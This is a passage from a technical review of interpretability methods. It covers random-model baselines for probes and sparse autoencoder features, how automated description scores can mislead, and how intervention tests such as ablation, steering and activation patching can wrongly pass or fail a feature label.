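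*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* applies the test to probes, which are simple classifiers trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Probes on every layer of BERT predicted whether a film review was positive far better than chance. But no layer was statistically distinguishable from the same layer in 100 randomized copies of the model. For parts of speech, only the middle layers beat the randomized copies. The other layers also contain information about parts of speech, but much of it comes from the word itself and remains after passing through random layers.

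A third experiment used Pythia-160M to predict the latitude and longitude of places from their names. This time the randomized copies kept the trained embeddings, the lists of numbers that represent each token at the model's input. The embeddings alone accounted for about 45 percent of the variation in the coordinates. Random layers reduced that to about 38 percent, while trained layers raised it slightly, and by the final layers the trained model was clearly ahead. Both models had the same embeddings, so the comparison isolated what the later layers added.

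### Scores for features of randomized models

Heap, Lawson and colleagues (2025), in *Automated Interpretability Metrics Do Not Distinguish Trained and Random Transformers*, ran the comparison on SAE features. They used Pythia models with 70 million to 6.9 billion parameters and altered each one in four ways.

| Variant | What the researchers changed | What remains |
|---|---|---|
| Step-0 | They used the model as it was before training | The architecture, and a fixed random embedding for each token |
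| Re-randomized, including embeddings | They replaced all weights with noise of the same mean and variance | The same, plus the overall scale of the trained weights |
| Re-randomized, excluding embeddings | They did the same but kept the trained input and output embeddings | Whatever training put into the embeddings |
| Noise control | They kept the trained weights but gave each token fresh noise as its embedding every time it appeared | The trained weights, with no information about the text |

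The team trained separate SAEs on several layers of each version and drew 100 features at random from each SAE. Llama 3.1 70B described the features and scored the descriptions, mainly by fuzzing, in which it judges whether marked tokens fit the description.

On the largest model, the results for the trained version and the three randomized versions overlapped, while the noise control stayed near chance. The 16 control features printed in the appendix scored between 0.39 and 0.57, where 0.5 is chance. Detection scores showed a similar pattern. The gap between trained and randomized versions was wider in the smallest models, so the scores do reflect training in some models.

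A hundred features per SAE is a small sample. Individual scores in the printed examples from the trained model have a standard deviation of about 0.11, so a difference of up to 0.03 between two averages could easily be noise. The trained model may therefore have a small advantage that this experiment couldn't detect. It can't have a large one, at least for Pythia models and the web text the team used.

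### Token entropy separates the features that the scores do not

Heap and colleagues also measured how many different tokens fire each feature. Take a feature's strongest examples, and let $p_t$ be the share of its total activation that falls on token $t$. The token entropy is

$$H = -\sum_t p_t \log p_t$$

If a feature puts 90 percent of its activation on "record" and 10 percent on "records", its entropy is 0.47 bits. If it spreads its activation evenly over eight tokens, its entropy is 3 bits. (The published values appear to be rescaled to run from 0 to 1.)

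Features of the randomized models usually had low entropy, firing on only one or a few tokens. In the trained models, entropy rose from layer to layer. These examples are from Pythia-6.9B, and the randomized ones are from the version that kept the trained embeddings.

| Version and layer | What fires the feature | Description, shortened | Entropy | Score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Randomized, 16 | "record" | The word "record" | 0.001 | 0.969 |
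| Randomized, 12 | "hand", often in "on the other hand" | Body parts or things held in the hand | 0.030 | 0.917 |
| Randomized, 12 | "unted", as in "haunted" | The token "ol" | 0.025 | 0.926 |
| Trained, 16 | House numbers in street addresses | Numbers used as identifiers | 0.414 | 0.957 |
| Trained, 20 | Parts of names such as Dunham and Jolie | Segments of surnames | 0.639 | 0.900 |
| Trained, 28 | "Procter", as in Procter & Gamble | Short fragments of words | 0.423 | 0.713 |

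A feature that fires on one token is the easiest kind to describe, and even a bad description of it may score well. "Body parts" is wrong for a feature that fires on "on the other hand", but it still leads the scorer to the word "hand". The score for the "ol" description is harder to explain, because "ol" has nothing to do with the examples. The scorer presumably relied on something else, possibly the number of marks, which Chen found could give away the answer in other fuzzing tests.

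By contrast, the "Procter" feature comes from a trained model and scores only 0.713, because the explainer missed a pattern that isn't hard for a person to recognize. Comparing average scores therefore means comparing easy features in the randomized model with harder ones in the trained model, and the averages can be equal even though the features are very different.

High entropy alone isn't evidence of learning, since the noise control had it too. Only the trained model produced a group of features with both high entropy and high scores. In the randomized versions, scores fell as entropy rose.

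*Single-Token Features as Extreme Monosemanticity*, a study of 3.5 million features in five models, found that single-token features are concentrated in layer 0. That fits the rise in entropy across the layers of the trained models. But low entropy doesn't rule out learning. A feature that fires on "stop" only after "don't" or "won't" would have an entropy near zero, yet the model must use the context to produce it.

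### SAEs with random parts

Heap and colleagues randomized the model and trained the SAE normally. Korznikov, Galichin and colleagues (2026), in *Sanity Checks for Sparse Autoencoders*, did the reverse. They kept the trained model and restricted what the SAE could learn, in three ways:

- In a **frozen-decoder** SAE, each feature's direction is random and never changes. The encoder, which decides when the feature fires, trains as usual.
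- In a **soft-frozen** SAE, each direction starts at random and can move, but its cosine similarity with the starting direction must stay at 0.8 or more. (Cosine similarity is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones.)
- In a **frozen-encoder** SAE, the encoder's weights are random and fixed, so training adjusts only the firing thresholds and the decoder.

The main experiments used layer 12 of Gemma-2-2B, with about 74,000 features per SAE and roughly 160 active at a time. To test interpretability, the researchers had GPT-4o-mini describe 200 features of each SAE from the examples that activated them most strongly, then scored the descriptions by detection. The fully trained SAE averaged 0.90 and the best restricted one 0.87.

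That result is limited evidence against descriptions, because it comes from the soft-frozen SAE, whose encoder trained freely. A description is a claim about what activates a feature, and the encoder determines that. The relevant comparison is the SAE with a frozen encoder, where only about 30 percent of features scored above 0.7. That is a large drop, but it also means 0.7 is a poor standard, since that many features with random encoder weights pass it.

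Those features are only partly random, because the model is still trained, and random directions in a trained model can pick out similar texts, as they did in BERT. Beating a restricted SAE shows that the SAE's training added something, but it doesn't show whether the model learned the concept.

### Sparse probing and RAVEL

The other two main comparisons test how useful features are. In sparse probing, the researcher finds the feature whose average activation differs most between texts with and without a concept, such as positive sentiment, and trains a probe on that feature alone. Guessing gives an accuracy of 0.5.

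RAVEL tests whether editing features can change one fact without changing others. The model processes a statement such as "Paris is in France", and the SAE encodes its internal state at "Paris". A learned mask selects some features and replaces their activations with those from "Tokyo". The SAE then decodes the result into a state from which the model continues. A successful edit makes the model place Paris in Japan but still give French as the language Parisians speak. The score averages how often the target fact changes and how often the other facts stay the same.

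Korznikov and colleagues report these averages over three runs for one SAE design, BatchTopK:

| SAE | Variation rebuilt | Sparse probing | RAVEL editing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully trained | 0.85 | 0.72 | 0.72 |
| Soft-frozen decoder | 0.79 | 0.66 | 0.73 |
| Frozen decoder | 0.57 | 0.69 | 0.55 |
| Frozen encoder | 0.48 | 0.64 | 0.64 |

The paper's summary says that random baselines match trained SAEs in probing (0.69 against 0.72) and editing (0.73 against 0.72). But those scores come from two different baselines, the frozen decoder in probing and the soft-frozen decoder in editing, and neither does as well on the other test. An edit that changed nothing would score about 0.5 on RAVEL, because it would leave every other fact the same, so the frozen decoder's 0.55 is close to no success. In the two other layers the team tested, a later one in Gemma and one in Llama-3-8B, every SAE scored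 between 0.48 and 0.53, including the fully trained ones, so RAVEL is of little use for judging any of them there.

Across all three places and two SAE designs, the trained SAE was significantly better in 21 of 30 probing comparisons and 20 of 30 editing comparisons. It is therefore too strong to say that the random baselines match trained SAEs, though the gaps are often uncomfortably small. Training improves probing scores especially little. Korznikov and colleagues point out that among tens of thousands of features, some will line up with almost any concept by chance.

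The soft-frozen SAE also learns more than its name suggests. Suppose a feature starts at a random direction $r$, and a concept has the direction $c$, perpendicular to it. Training may move the feature to

$$d = 0.8\,r + 0.6\,c$$

which keeps a cosine similarity of 0.8 with $r$ and has one of 0.6 with the concept. In Gemma's state of 2,304 numbers, two random directions typically have a cosine similarity of only about 0.02. Korznikov and colleagues calculate that the soft-frozen SAE has practically no chance of getting within 0.8 of a given concept. That is correct, but 0.6 may be plenty for an edit.

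Their stricter runs support this reading. Requiring a similarity of 0.95 lowered the editing score from 0.73 to 0.68, and freezing the directions at the same kind of random start lowered it to 0.56. So a small amount of learned movement accounts for most of the editing success.

### Rebuilding the data without finding its features

Nobody knows the true features in real models, so Korznikov and colleagues also made artificial data. Each state was a list of 100 numbers, the sum of about 20 of 3,200 random directions. They trained four SAE designs with the right number of features and the right number active at a time.

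When every direction was equally common, BatchTopK rebuilt 67 percent of the variation, but only 3 of the 3,200 true directions closely matched any of its features. TopK, which keeps a fixed number of features active on every input, recovered 99.9 percent of the directions, so recovering them was possible. In a more realistic version, where some directions were far more common than others, all four designs rebuilt about 71 percent of the variation. TopK recovered 43 percent of the true directions, while the other three recovered only 7 to 9 percent, nearly all of which were among the most common.

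Real concepts occur together in ways that this data leaves out. TopK's advantage also disappeared on real activations, where its frozen versions again came close to the trained one. The experiment still shows that an SAE can reconstruct the model's state well without its features being the ones the model uses. A description can correctly state when a feature fires even if that feature is an arbitrary mixture of the true ones. Rare concepts are the most likely to be missing from the SAE's features.

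### What the random baselines refute

The comparisons show only that a high average score is not enough to conclude that the SAE has found things the model learned to compute. Heap and colleagues claim no more than this, and say that SAEs may capture information from trained models that random models lack. Korznikov and colleagues likewise call their paper a critique of evaluation methods rather than a verdict on SAEs.

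The label "record" is accurate for the feature in the randomized model, because the feature fires almost only on that word. Anyone who only wants to know what makes a feature fire can still use such labels, subject to the checks on precision and recall.

Nor should it be surprising that a random network has describable features. Text is already sparse, since any passage mentions only a few of the things that text can mention. Write the input as $x = Dz$, where $z$ lists what is present (mostly zeros) and the columns of $D$ are directions. A random layer that multiplies by a matrix $W$ gives

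$$Wx = (WD)z$$

The directions have changed but the sparse list $z$ has not, so an SAE can look for it much as before. Real layers do more than multiply by a matrix. In toy experiments by Heap and colleagues, random networks seemed to make their inputs sparser. Heap and colleagues leave open whether random networks mostly preserve the structure of text or add to it. The noise control fits either explanation, because it destroys the link between a token and its embedding.

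Earlier work had found clearer differences. Heap and colleagues cite a 2023 Anthropic study in which description scores separated a trained one-layer model from a random one, and the results from their own smallest models agree with it. They also cite work on chess, where SAEs extracted much more meaningful structure from trained models than from random ones. Their explanation is that useful chess concepts, such as a knight attacking two pieces at once, needn't be rare in the way words are.

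Researchers made similar points in a forum thread, *Can somebody ELI5 how much I should update on the recent SAE*. One blamed the evaluation method and expected features from random networks to be much worse. Another said a random model's SAE wouldn't contain, for example, a feature that tracks a token's position. The thread also quotes the 2023 study, whose researchers could make little sense of the random model's features apart from the single-token ones. These replies defend particular features that someone has examined, but they don't support an average score reported without a baseline.

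### How to run the comparison

The right baseline depends on the claim.

| Claim | Baseline |
|---|---|
| The model learned this | Randomize all the weights |
| The later layers added it | Randomize those layers and keep the trained embeddings |
| This unit matters, not just its layer | Randomly rotate the layer's activations |
| The SAE's training found what fires the feature | Freeze the encoder at random |
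| The SAE's training found a direction that controls the output | Freeze the decoder at random |

Everything else should stay the same, including the texts, the explainer, the scorer and the SAE settings. A randomized model needs a new SAE and new descriptions, because the old features have no counterpart in it. Korznikov and colleagues recommend training all three restricted SAEs alongside the one under test, repeating the runs where possible, and examining the gap on each measure separately.

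Comparing features of similar token entropy also helps, because many easy single-word features can otherwise hide a real advantage among the harder ones.

The calculation is slightly different for a single label. If 24 of 100 features from a randomized model score at least as high as the label does, the label's p-value is about 0.25 (25/101), and the score is no evidence of learning. If the researcher chose the feature because it had the highest score among 100, the fair comparison is with the highest score among 100 features from each randomized model.

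Computing time is the main obstacle. Rotating activations or shuffling labels takes almost no computation, but Heap and colleagues needed about 70 hours on one high-end GPU for each version of the 6.9-billion-parameter model. Twenty randomized copies would take 1,400 hours. Twenty copies of the 160-million-parameter model would take only 20 hours, but the results may not hold for the larger model, because the gap between trained and randomized models shrank as the models grew.

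## Testing a label by intervention

The checks so far only record a unit's activations. An intervention changes an activation while the model runs, so it can provide evidence for two claims that recordings can't settle: that the unit affects the output as the label implies, and that the model relies on the unit when it runs normally.

Before intervening on a unit, the researcher should write down what they expect to happen to the output if the label is right. A label such as "years" allows more than one prediction, because the unit may only mark that a year is present, or later layers may use its activation to determine which year it is. Without a written prediction, it's easy to read almost any change in the output as a success.

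The next step is to choose a task that depends on the concept and that the model already solves. Huang and colleagues, who tested descriptions of GPT-2 XL's neurons this way, require the model to get every prompt in the task right, so that its ordinary mistakes can't pass for effects of the intervention. The researcher then chooses an intervention:

- Ablation sets the unit's activation to zero or to its average, to test whether the model does worse without it.
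- Steering raises the activation or adds the unit's direction to the model's state, to test whether the unit can push the output towards the concept.
- An interchange intervention gives the unit the activation it had on a different input, to test whether the unit carries the difference between the two inputs.

The new activation should stay within the unit's range on ordinary text. The researcher compares the effect with those of control interventions, measures what else changes in the output, and repeats the test on prompts that played no part in choosing the unit, the layer or the strength. These prompts need different wording and content, because Makelov and colleagues found that a direction trained on sentences with only a few names could overfit to them.

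### What each intervention can support

| Intervention | What a success supports | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| Ablation | On these prompts, the output depends on the unit | What information the unit supplies |
| Steering | The unit can push the output towards the concept at the strengths tested | Whether the model ever uses it that way |
| Interchange | The unit's activation can carry the difference between two inputs to the output | Whether the effect takes the model's usual route |

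All three interventions test the claim that changing the unit changes the output as described. Ablation and interchange interventions, when done with natural values, also give some evidence that the model uses the unit when no one intervenes. None of them shows what activates the unit. To find out whether the label distinguishes the unit from similar ones, the researcher has to run the same intervention on those too. If dozens of other "plural nouns" features have the same effect, the label doesn't distinguish between them.

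Ablation and steering can give different results for the same unit. Bal (2026), in *From Geometric Recovery to Causal Validation*, trained SAEs on a small artificial model whose true concepts were known. Some features never fired when their matching concept was present, so ablating them had no effect, but steering them changed the output for that concept and little else. The model had stored pairs of concepts at opposite ends of one direction. An SAE feature can't have a negative activation, so it fires for only one concept in the pair, but a researcher can control either concept by adding or subtracting the feature's direction. The feature therefore can't be used to detect the second concept, even though it can be used to steer it.

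### A worked example: "The year after Y is"

Suppose a unit is labeled "years", and the model completes the prompt "The year after 2023 is" with 2024. The researcher runs "The year after 2000 is", records the unit's activation on the year, and runs the 2023 prompt again with that activation in place of the unit's own. If the unit passes the prompt's year to the rest of the model, the answer should change to 2001.

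If the answer is still 2024, Huang and colleagues conclude that the unit does not encode years in a way that affects the answer on this task. An answer such as "the" is also a failure but is worth recording separately, because the swap may have damaged the model.

The interchange intervention accuracy (IIA) is the share of prompt pairs for which the swap produces the predicted answer:

$$\text{IIA} = \frac{\text{pairs in which the swap gives the predicted answer}}{\text{pairs tested}}$$

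Pairs of prompts with the same answer should not count toward interchange intervention accuracy (IIA). If a task has two equally common answers, such as a past or a present verb, about half of all randomly drawn pairs have the same answer, so a unit with no effect on the output would still get an IIA of about 50 percent.

Swapping one year for another tests only whether the unit encodes which year appears. A unit labeled "years" might instead mark that a year is present, with an activation of about 6 on every year. Replacing one 6 with another would then change nothing, though the label may be a good one. A prompt without a year is a better source for testing that reading, and Huang and colleagues include such inputs by putting a word like "college" where the year would go. If the unit marks the presence of a year, inserting its activation from the "college" prompt should make the model less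 likely to answer with a year.

Now suppose the year swap succeeds in 12 of 100 pairs, and the same swap with random units succeeds in 10 of 100. The standard error of the difference is

$$\sqrt{\frac{0.12\times 0.88}{100}+\frac{0.10\times 0.90}{100}}\approx 0.044$$

or about 4.4 points. The observed gap of 2 points is less than half of that, and the true difference could plausibly lie anywhere from −7 to +11 points, so the result is no evidence for the label. At these rates, the researcher would need roughly 1,900 pairs in each group before a 2-point gap stood out from chance, and even then the unit would explain very little of how the model finds the next year. A result of 60 against 10 would be nearly nine standard errors apart.

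### Keeping the change within the natural range

Setting a unit to zero sounds like removing it, but zero may be an unusual value for that unit. Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, put ablations and interchanges on one scale. Let $a$ be the unit's activation on a prompt, $a'$ its activation on a partner prompt with the opposite answer, $m$ the midpoint between them, and $v$ the value that the researcher sets. The dose is

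$$\lambda = \frac{2(m-v)}{a'-a}$$

A dose of 1 leaves the unit unchanged, and a dose of −1 fully swaps it with the partner prompt. A dose of 0 puts the unit at the midpoint, where it no longer favours either answer.

Suppose the unit's activation is 8 on a true statement and 2 on its false partner. Setting it to zero on the true statement gives a dose of −1.67, well past a full swap. On the false statement, the same ablation gives a dose of +1.67, exaggerating the signal the researcher meant to remove. Averaging over both kinds of statement would mix two opposite interventions. SAE features are safer to set to zero because nearly all of them are already at zero on any given token.

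Combining values from different natural states can produce an unnatural one. *Addressing divergent representations from causal interventions on neural networks* (Grant, Han and colleagues, 2025) illustrates this with a circle. If the natural states of two units fill a circle of radius 5 around zero, then (5, 0) and (0, 5) are both natural. Taking the first number from one and the second from the other gives (5, 5), which is outside the circle, about 7.1 from the centre. In the paper's tests, three common kinds of intervention all moved the model's states away from the natural ones.

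Grant and colleagues call such a shift harmless if later layers ignore it and "pernicious" if it activates pathways that the model doesn't normally use. Whether a shift is harmless depends partly on the claim being made. A researcher who only wants to control the output may not care which pathways produce the effect, but the pathways matter a great deal to a claim about how the model normally works.

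### Keeping the reconstruction error in SAE edits

An SAE doesn't rebuild the model's state exactly. Write the state as $h = b + Dz + e$, where the columns of $D$ are the feature directions, $z$ lists the feature activations, $b$ is a constant and $e$ is the reconstruction error. If the researcher changes $z$ to $z'$ and gives the model $b + Dz'$, the model loses $e$ too, and its output may change for that reason alone. Lamsiyah and colleagues therefore recommend adding the error back:

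$$h' = b + Dz' + e = h + D(z'-z)$$

For example, let the state be (3, 4.5), let $b$ be zero, and let the only active feature have the direction (0.6, 0.8) and an activation of 5. The SAE rebuilds the state as (3, 4), so the error is (0, 0.5). Passing on the rebuilt state without editing the feature therefore changes the second coordinate from 4.5 to 4. With the formula, the state stays at (3, 4.5) if the activation is left at 5, and ablating the feature gives (0, 0.5).

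If the error $e$ is kept, it still contains any part of the concept that the SAE failed to capture, and ablating features can't remove that part.

### Controls and unintended effects

Almost any change inside a model alters its output a little, so the effect needs something to stand against:

- Putting the unit's own activation back should change nothing. If it does, the code has a fault or the edit has dropped the reconstruction error.
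- Taking the activation from a prompt with the same year but different wording should leave the answer at 2024.
- Changes of the same size to random units show how much of the effect any disturbance would produce.
- Copying the model's whole state from the source prompt at the same place shows whether that place carries the relevant information at all.

Random units make a weak control if their activations hardly vary. *Refit the Probe* (Jiang, 2026) also compares each tested direction with random directions along which the model's state varies by a similar amount. Huang and colleagues add a harder comparison, with units chosen only because their activations track the concept. If changing units chosen by their descriptions has less effect than changing those units, the descriptions are a poor guide to which units to change.

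Measuring unintended effects can also correct a label. If the swap from 2000 turns 2024 into 2001, the researcher can try it on "The number after 2023 is". If that answer also changes, this suggests that the unit represents numbers in general. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of interpretability for AI safety, lists specificity along with two other criteria. These are whether removing the feature removes the concept from the model's responses, and whether activating that feature alone produces the behaviour.

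### How a wrong label can pass

The simplest way to pass a wrong label is to steer too hard. Every feature's direction promotes some tokens, and strong enough steering will force those tokens into the output whether or not the model ever uses the feature that way. Grant and colleagues cite experiments that multiplied features' values by up to 15. The remedy is to steer at several strengths, including natural ones, and to repeat each with random directions of the same length. A large effect at high strengths doesn't imply even a small one at natural strengths. In the experiments by Ahmad and colleagues, the contributions of later units changed almost linearly at strengths between −1 and 1, and levelled off outside that range.

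Directions that researchers train to produce an effect need a further check. Distributed alignment search (DAS) looks for a direction in the model's state along which swapping the activation produces the predicted answer. *Whose Effect Is It?* (Tanyel and Ayvaz, 2026) compared swaps along such directions with copying the whole state. In one small model judging a film review, swapping along a DAS direction in the last state before the output moved the answer about three times as far as copying that entire state.

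Part of a state can have a larger effect than the whole state because the rest may have the opposite effect. When researchers split a state into perpendicular parts, the parts' effects add up approximately to the effect of the whole. If the whole moves the answer by 1 and one part moves it by 3, the rest must move it by about −2. Training that keeps rewarding a larger effect will find the part that moves the answer by 3. Tanyel and Ayvaz removed most of the excess by changing only the training objective. The effects of SAE features needn't add up in this way, but the whole-state copy is still a useful reference for them.

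The patching illusion that Makelov and colleagues described is harder to spot, because its effect can be exactly the right size. As in the earlier three-number example, the patch reads a number that doesn't affect the model's output and uses it to change one that is normally inactive. In their toy network, an input $x$ gives the state $(x, 0, x)$, and the output is twice the second number plus the third.

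If we run input 1, whose state is (1, 0, 1), but replace its value along the direction $(1, 1, 0)/\sqrt{2}$ with the value from input 5, the state becomes (3, 2, 1) and the output is $2 \times 2 + 1 = 5$. The patch produces the predicted answer, although the third number, which normally carries the input, is still 1.

Makelov and colleagues found the same thing in GPT-2 small on sentences such as "After Anna and Ben sat down, Ben handed a cup to", where the answer should be "Anna". They trained one direction among the neurons of layer 8, which earlier work had found to matter little for this task. They trained another in the residual stream, the running state that every layer reads and adds to. They then measured how far each patch reduced the model's preference for the right name. A reduction of more than 100 percent means that the average preference reverses.

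| What they swapped | Layer 8 neurons | Residual stream |
|---|---|---|
| The trained direction | 46.7% | 140.7% |
| Only the part of it that the relevant later components can read | 13.5% | 127.5% |
| Everything at that place | −8% | 123.6% |

The residual-stream direction passes the test, but most of the layer 8 direction's effect comes from a part of it that can't reach the output in an ordinary run. Makelov and colleagues found a direction with a stronger effect after replacing the layer's weights with random numbers. They recommend looking for directions in the residual stream, where information can't bypass the patch.

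Wu, Geiger and colleagues dispute both the evidence and the word "illusion" in *A Reply to Makelov et al. (2023)'s "Interpretability Illusion" Arguments* (2024). They point out that the layer 8 patch changed the model's answer in at most 4.2 percent of cases, which they would read as a failure to find anything. A researcher who required high IIA would have rejected that direction. But a direction that really contributes to the answer can also shift the model's preference halfway without changing the answer, so IIA alone isn't a reliable test.

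Their other objection is that the check can reject a true direction. In the toy network, the third number carries the input, but if we keep only the part of its direction that affects the output, the patched output is 1.8 instead of 5. The same calculation gives 2.6 for the illusory direction, so the check ranks the illusory direction above the true one. If we stretch what remains back to full length, both give 5, so the check still doesn't identify the true direction in this network.

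Swapping the three numbers one at a time distinguishes them, because only the third changes the output. But this assumes that the three numbers are the right parts to test, and Makelov and colleagues concede that a rotation of the toy network's state would make the illusory direction look like the true one. They argue that the choice of parts is easier to justify in real models, because the components of those models do recognisably different jobs.

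*Right Answer, Wrong Mechanism* (Liu and Chen, 2026) tested ways to detect such routes by planting hidden pathways in four language models. The pathways did nothing on the ordinary test prompts. Measuring a patched state's distance from natural states helped little, and on one task, patches that worked through a hidden pathway tended to be closer to natural states than genuine patches were. A better test forces each later neuron back into the range it has in ordinary runs with the same answer, then checks whether the model still gives the patched answer. This worked well when individual neurons left their natural range, but it was unreliable when only the combination of their activations was unusual.

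In unmodified GPT-2 and Pythia models, at most 0.8 percent of successful interventions relied on individual neurons outside their range. In Qwen2.5-7B, about 30 percent did in one setting, where Liu and Chen barred the search from using the genuine signal. The low figures are reassuring about ordinary patches, but they can't rule out routes in which every neuron looks normal.

### How a right label can fail

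A model may have more than one way to do a job. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) studied the name task in GPT-2 small and identified attention heads (components that move information between tokens) that copy the right name to the output. Ablating all of these heads together reduced the model's preference for the right name by only 5 percent, because other heads took over. *The Hydra Effect* (2023) found similar compensation between whole attention layers, and *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models* (2024) found it across ordinary training text, where it was partial and noisy.

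Ahmad and colleagues argue that much of this compensation exists before any ablation. Suppose a unit adds 10 to the score of the right answer, and a later unit that takes its output as input subtracts 3 in response. Ablating the first unit also removes the subtraction, so the score falls by only 7, and the later unit appears to have compensated for the loss.

Ablating units one at a time does not distinguish redundant units from irrelevant ones, but ablating them together does. *Conditional Co-Ablation* (2026) ranked eight known backup heads in GPT-2 small against the other heads in two ways. When it ranked heads by the effect of ablating each one alone, a backup head outranked a non-backup head 60 percent of the time, compared with 50 percent by chance. When it ranked them by how much that effect grew after the three main heads were removed, the figure rose to 94 percent. The control is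 to remove three random heads instead of the main ones.

The intervention may also be at the wrong token or layer. In one of the film reviews that Tanyel and Ayvaz used, the positive and negative versions differed in two words, and copying the state at either word alone moved the answer about half as far as copying the whole layer. If the whole-state control at one token doesn't change the answer, a null result for a single unit there is little evidence about its label. The layer where a probe reads a concept best is not a reliable guide to where to intervene. In every pretrained model that Jiang studied, that layer came several layers after the one where ablating the probe's direction did the most damage.

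A label can fail a test because the task is wrong for it. Huang and colleagues note that an early neuron labelled "numbers" may detect a number, while a later neuron with the same label may compare two numbers. They therefore use two tasks for each concept. They treat one success as strong evidence for the label, and become less confident in it with each failure.

Correct labels most often fail intervention tests when the concept is spread over many units. Jiang's example is a state that stores the same yes-or-no value twice, as $(y, y)$. Removing the first copy leaves $(0, y)$. If later layers read the second copy, the output doesn't change, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the model doesn't use $y$. If later layers read the first copy, the output collapses, and a researcher could wrongly conclude that the state no longer contains $y$.

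One cheap check is to train a new probe on the ablated states. In every case that Jiang checked, the new probe regained its original accuracy, so the ablation had not removed the concept. Jiang then removed one direction after another until new probes did no better than chance where possible, and compared the damage with that from removing equally many random directions. This cost two pretrained models 71 and 89 percent of their relative accuracy, against less than 3 percent for the random directions. Where removing one direction had suggested that the model didn't need the concept, removing all of them showed that it did. (The method can miss information that no linear probe can read.)

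SAEs can cause the same problem by splitting a concept between features. *Rethinking SAE Evaluation* describes features that share nearly the same colour direction but fire in different contexts. The two features in one pair fired 316 and 57 times, but only 7 times together. If a researcher ablates one, the other still represents colour almost everywhere it normally does. The researcher can instead ablate all the features with similar directions and compare the effect with that of ablating random groups of the same size. If only ablating the whole group has an effect, the label describes the group's role, and the claim about the single feature should be weaker.

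### Whether intervention should be the deciding test

Interventions can distinguish a signal the model uses from one that merely accompanies it, which recordings can't do. They also require a specific prediction, such as 2001, that will rarely come true by luck if the label is wrong. Anyone who plans to edit or steer a model through a unit needs this evidence anyway.

A drawback of intervention is that it tests a model the researcher has altered. The false passes show that an altered model can give the right answer by an unusual route, and the false failures show that its output can stay the same after it loses a unit it normally uses. Wu and colleagues would count a well-supported effect through an unusual route as a real discovery about the network. They are right if the claim is about what the network can be made to do, but the effect isn't evidence about what the network does on its own.

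Some uses of a label don't require an intervention test. If a unit fires when, and only when, a model writes insecure code, it can serve as an alarm even if ablating it changes nothing. Whether to trust that alarm depends on its precision and recall.

Researchers should therefore use interventions to judge claims about a unit's effect on the output, but only within the strengths and prompts tested. They need more evidence to claim that the model ordinarily uses the unit. Swapping in a value the unit takes on another natural input should change the output, copying the whole state from that input should have the same effect, and there should be some evidence of the path by which the effect reaches the output. A null result from ablating one unit should count for very little until the researcher has looked for other components that could compensate and shown that an intervention at that location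 could have changed the output.

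## How often labels fail when tested by intervention

Published failure rates for labels tested by intervention range from 9 to 77 percent. The studies tested different kinds of label and defined failure differently, so each rate means little without its units, control and denominator.

### Swapping neurons that share a description

The earliest of these tests used GPT-4's descriptions of the neurons in GPT-2 XL. Huang and colleagues chose four concepts (numbers, verbs, locations and time expressions) that cover 27 percent of the descriptions, or about 80,000 neurons. They gave GPT-2 XL two tasks per concept. The number tasks were converting miles to kilometres and comparing two years, and one of the location tasks was naming a country's capital.

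For each concept, they ranked neurons by how confidently the description method assigned them that concept, then replaced the top 1 percent's activations with those from a different prompt. They repeated this with larger groups, up to all the neurons. As controls, they did the same with random groups of the same size, and with groups of neurons that fired strongly on the concept's words in the test prompts and weakly on other words.

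On most tasks, neurons chosen by their descriptions produced the predicted answer about as often as random neurons did. The exception was numbers, where the descriptions beat random choice but still did far worse than choosing neurons by the correlation between their activations and the concept's words. Huang and colleagues conclude that anyone using the descriptions to decide which neurons to edit might as well pick at random.

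The result counts against the descriptions, not against correlational evidence in general. The correlation ranking also used nothing but activations, and it found neurons that mattered. In the first layer, the 20 percent of neurons with the highest correlation accounted for 80 percent of the effect. The recordings therefore held useful information about which neurons to change, and most of it was lost when GPT-4 turned a few strong excerpts into a phrase. (Even the best-scoring descriptions had poor precision and recall, as the section on scores explained.)

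The comparison wasn't quite fair to the descriptions, though, because the correlation ranking used the test prompts, while GPT-4 had seen only web text. Some concepts also had few descriptions to rank. Only 0.3 percent of descriptions concern time expressions, for example, so unless a layer has unusually many of them, most of the neurons in its top 1 percent must have descriptions of something else. Numbers, the one concept for which descriptions beat random choice, also has the most descriptions, at 13 percent.

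Huang and colleagues found no task in which changing a single neuron changed the answer as predicted. A fifth of a GPT-2 XL layer is 1,280 neurons. In the middle and later layers, even changing a whole layer had no effect unless the researchers changed several consecutive layers together. The experiment therefore doesn't give a failure rate for individual labels, but it shows that these descriptions were a poor guide to which groups of neurons to change. Researchers now seldom choose this model's neurons as the unit to study.

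### Steering with labelled features

*AxBench* (2025) tested SAE features against other ways of steering a model. Its Concept500 collection pairs concepts with SAE features that are supposed to represent them. The test raises a feature's activation while the model answers an instruction. A language model then rates the answer from 0 to 2 on each of three criteria: whether it includes the concept, is fluent and follows the instruction. The final score is the harmonic mean of the three ratings, so an answer rated 0 on any of them scores 0 overall.

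On the instruction-tuned version of Gemma-2-9B, the features scored 0.191 at layer 20 and 0.140 at layer 31, far below the score of about 1.07 for asking for the concept in the prompt.

Arad, Mueller and Belinkov (2025), in *SAEs Are Good for Steering*, argued that the fault lay partly in how researchers choose features. A feature that detects a concept in the text need not be one that makes the model write about it. To separate the two roles, they projected each feature's direction onto the vocabulary, as VocabProj does, and kept the 20 tokens it promotes most. They then gave each feature two scores based on this list:

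- The input score is the share of the tokens that most activate the feature that are also on the list.
- The output score is how much steering the feature raises the probability of the best-placed token on the list.

For the output score, they ran the model on the neutral prompt "In my experience," and added ten times the largest activation of any feature at that point. If the best-placed token has probability $p$ and rank $r$ in a vocabulary of $|V|$ tokens, then

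$$P = \left(1-\frac{r}{|V|}\right)p, \qquad S_{\text{out}} = P_{\text{steered}} - P_{\text{normal}}$$

A likely token has a rank near the top, so the score is close to the gain in probability.

One feature at layer 8 of Gemma-2-2B fires on forms of "primary" and has an input score of 0.82, but its output score is only 0.000005. Weak steering had no visible effect, and strong steering made the model repeat "school", as if the previous word had been "primary". A feature at layer 22 has an input score of 0 and an output score of 0.81. Steering it at a suitable strength made the model write a coherent sentence about a girl's messy hair.

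Arad and colleagues computed input and output scores for 100 random features from every layer, or 2,600 in Gemma-2-2B and 4,200 in Gemma-2-9B. Few features scored high on both. In the first half of each model, features tended to have high input scores and output scores near zero. In the last third the pattern was reversed, and many features in the layers between scored low on both. Even the few that scored high on both were awkward to steer with. For example, one whose list begins with "contact" made the model repeat "lenses".

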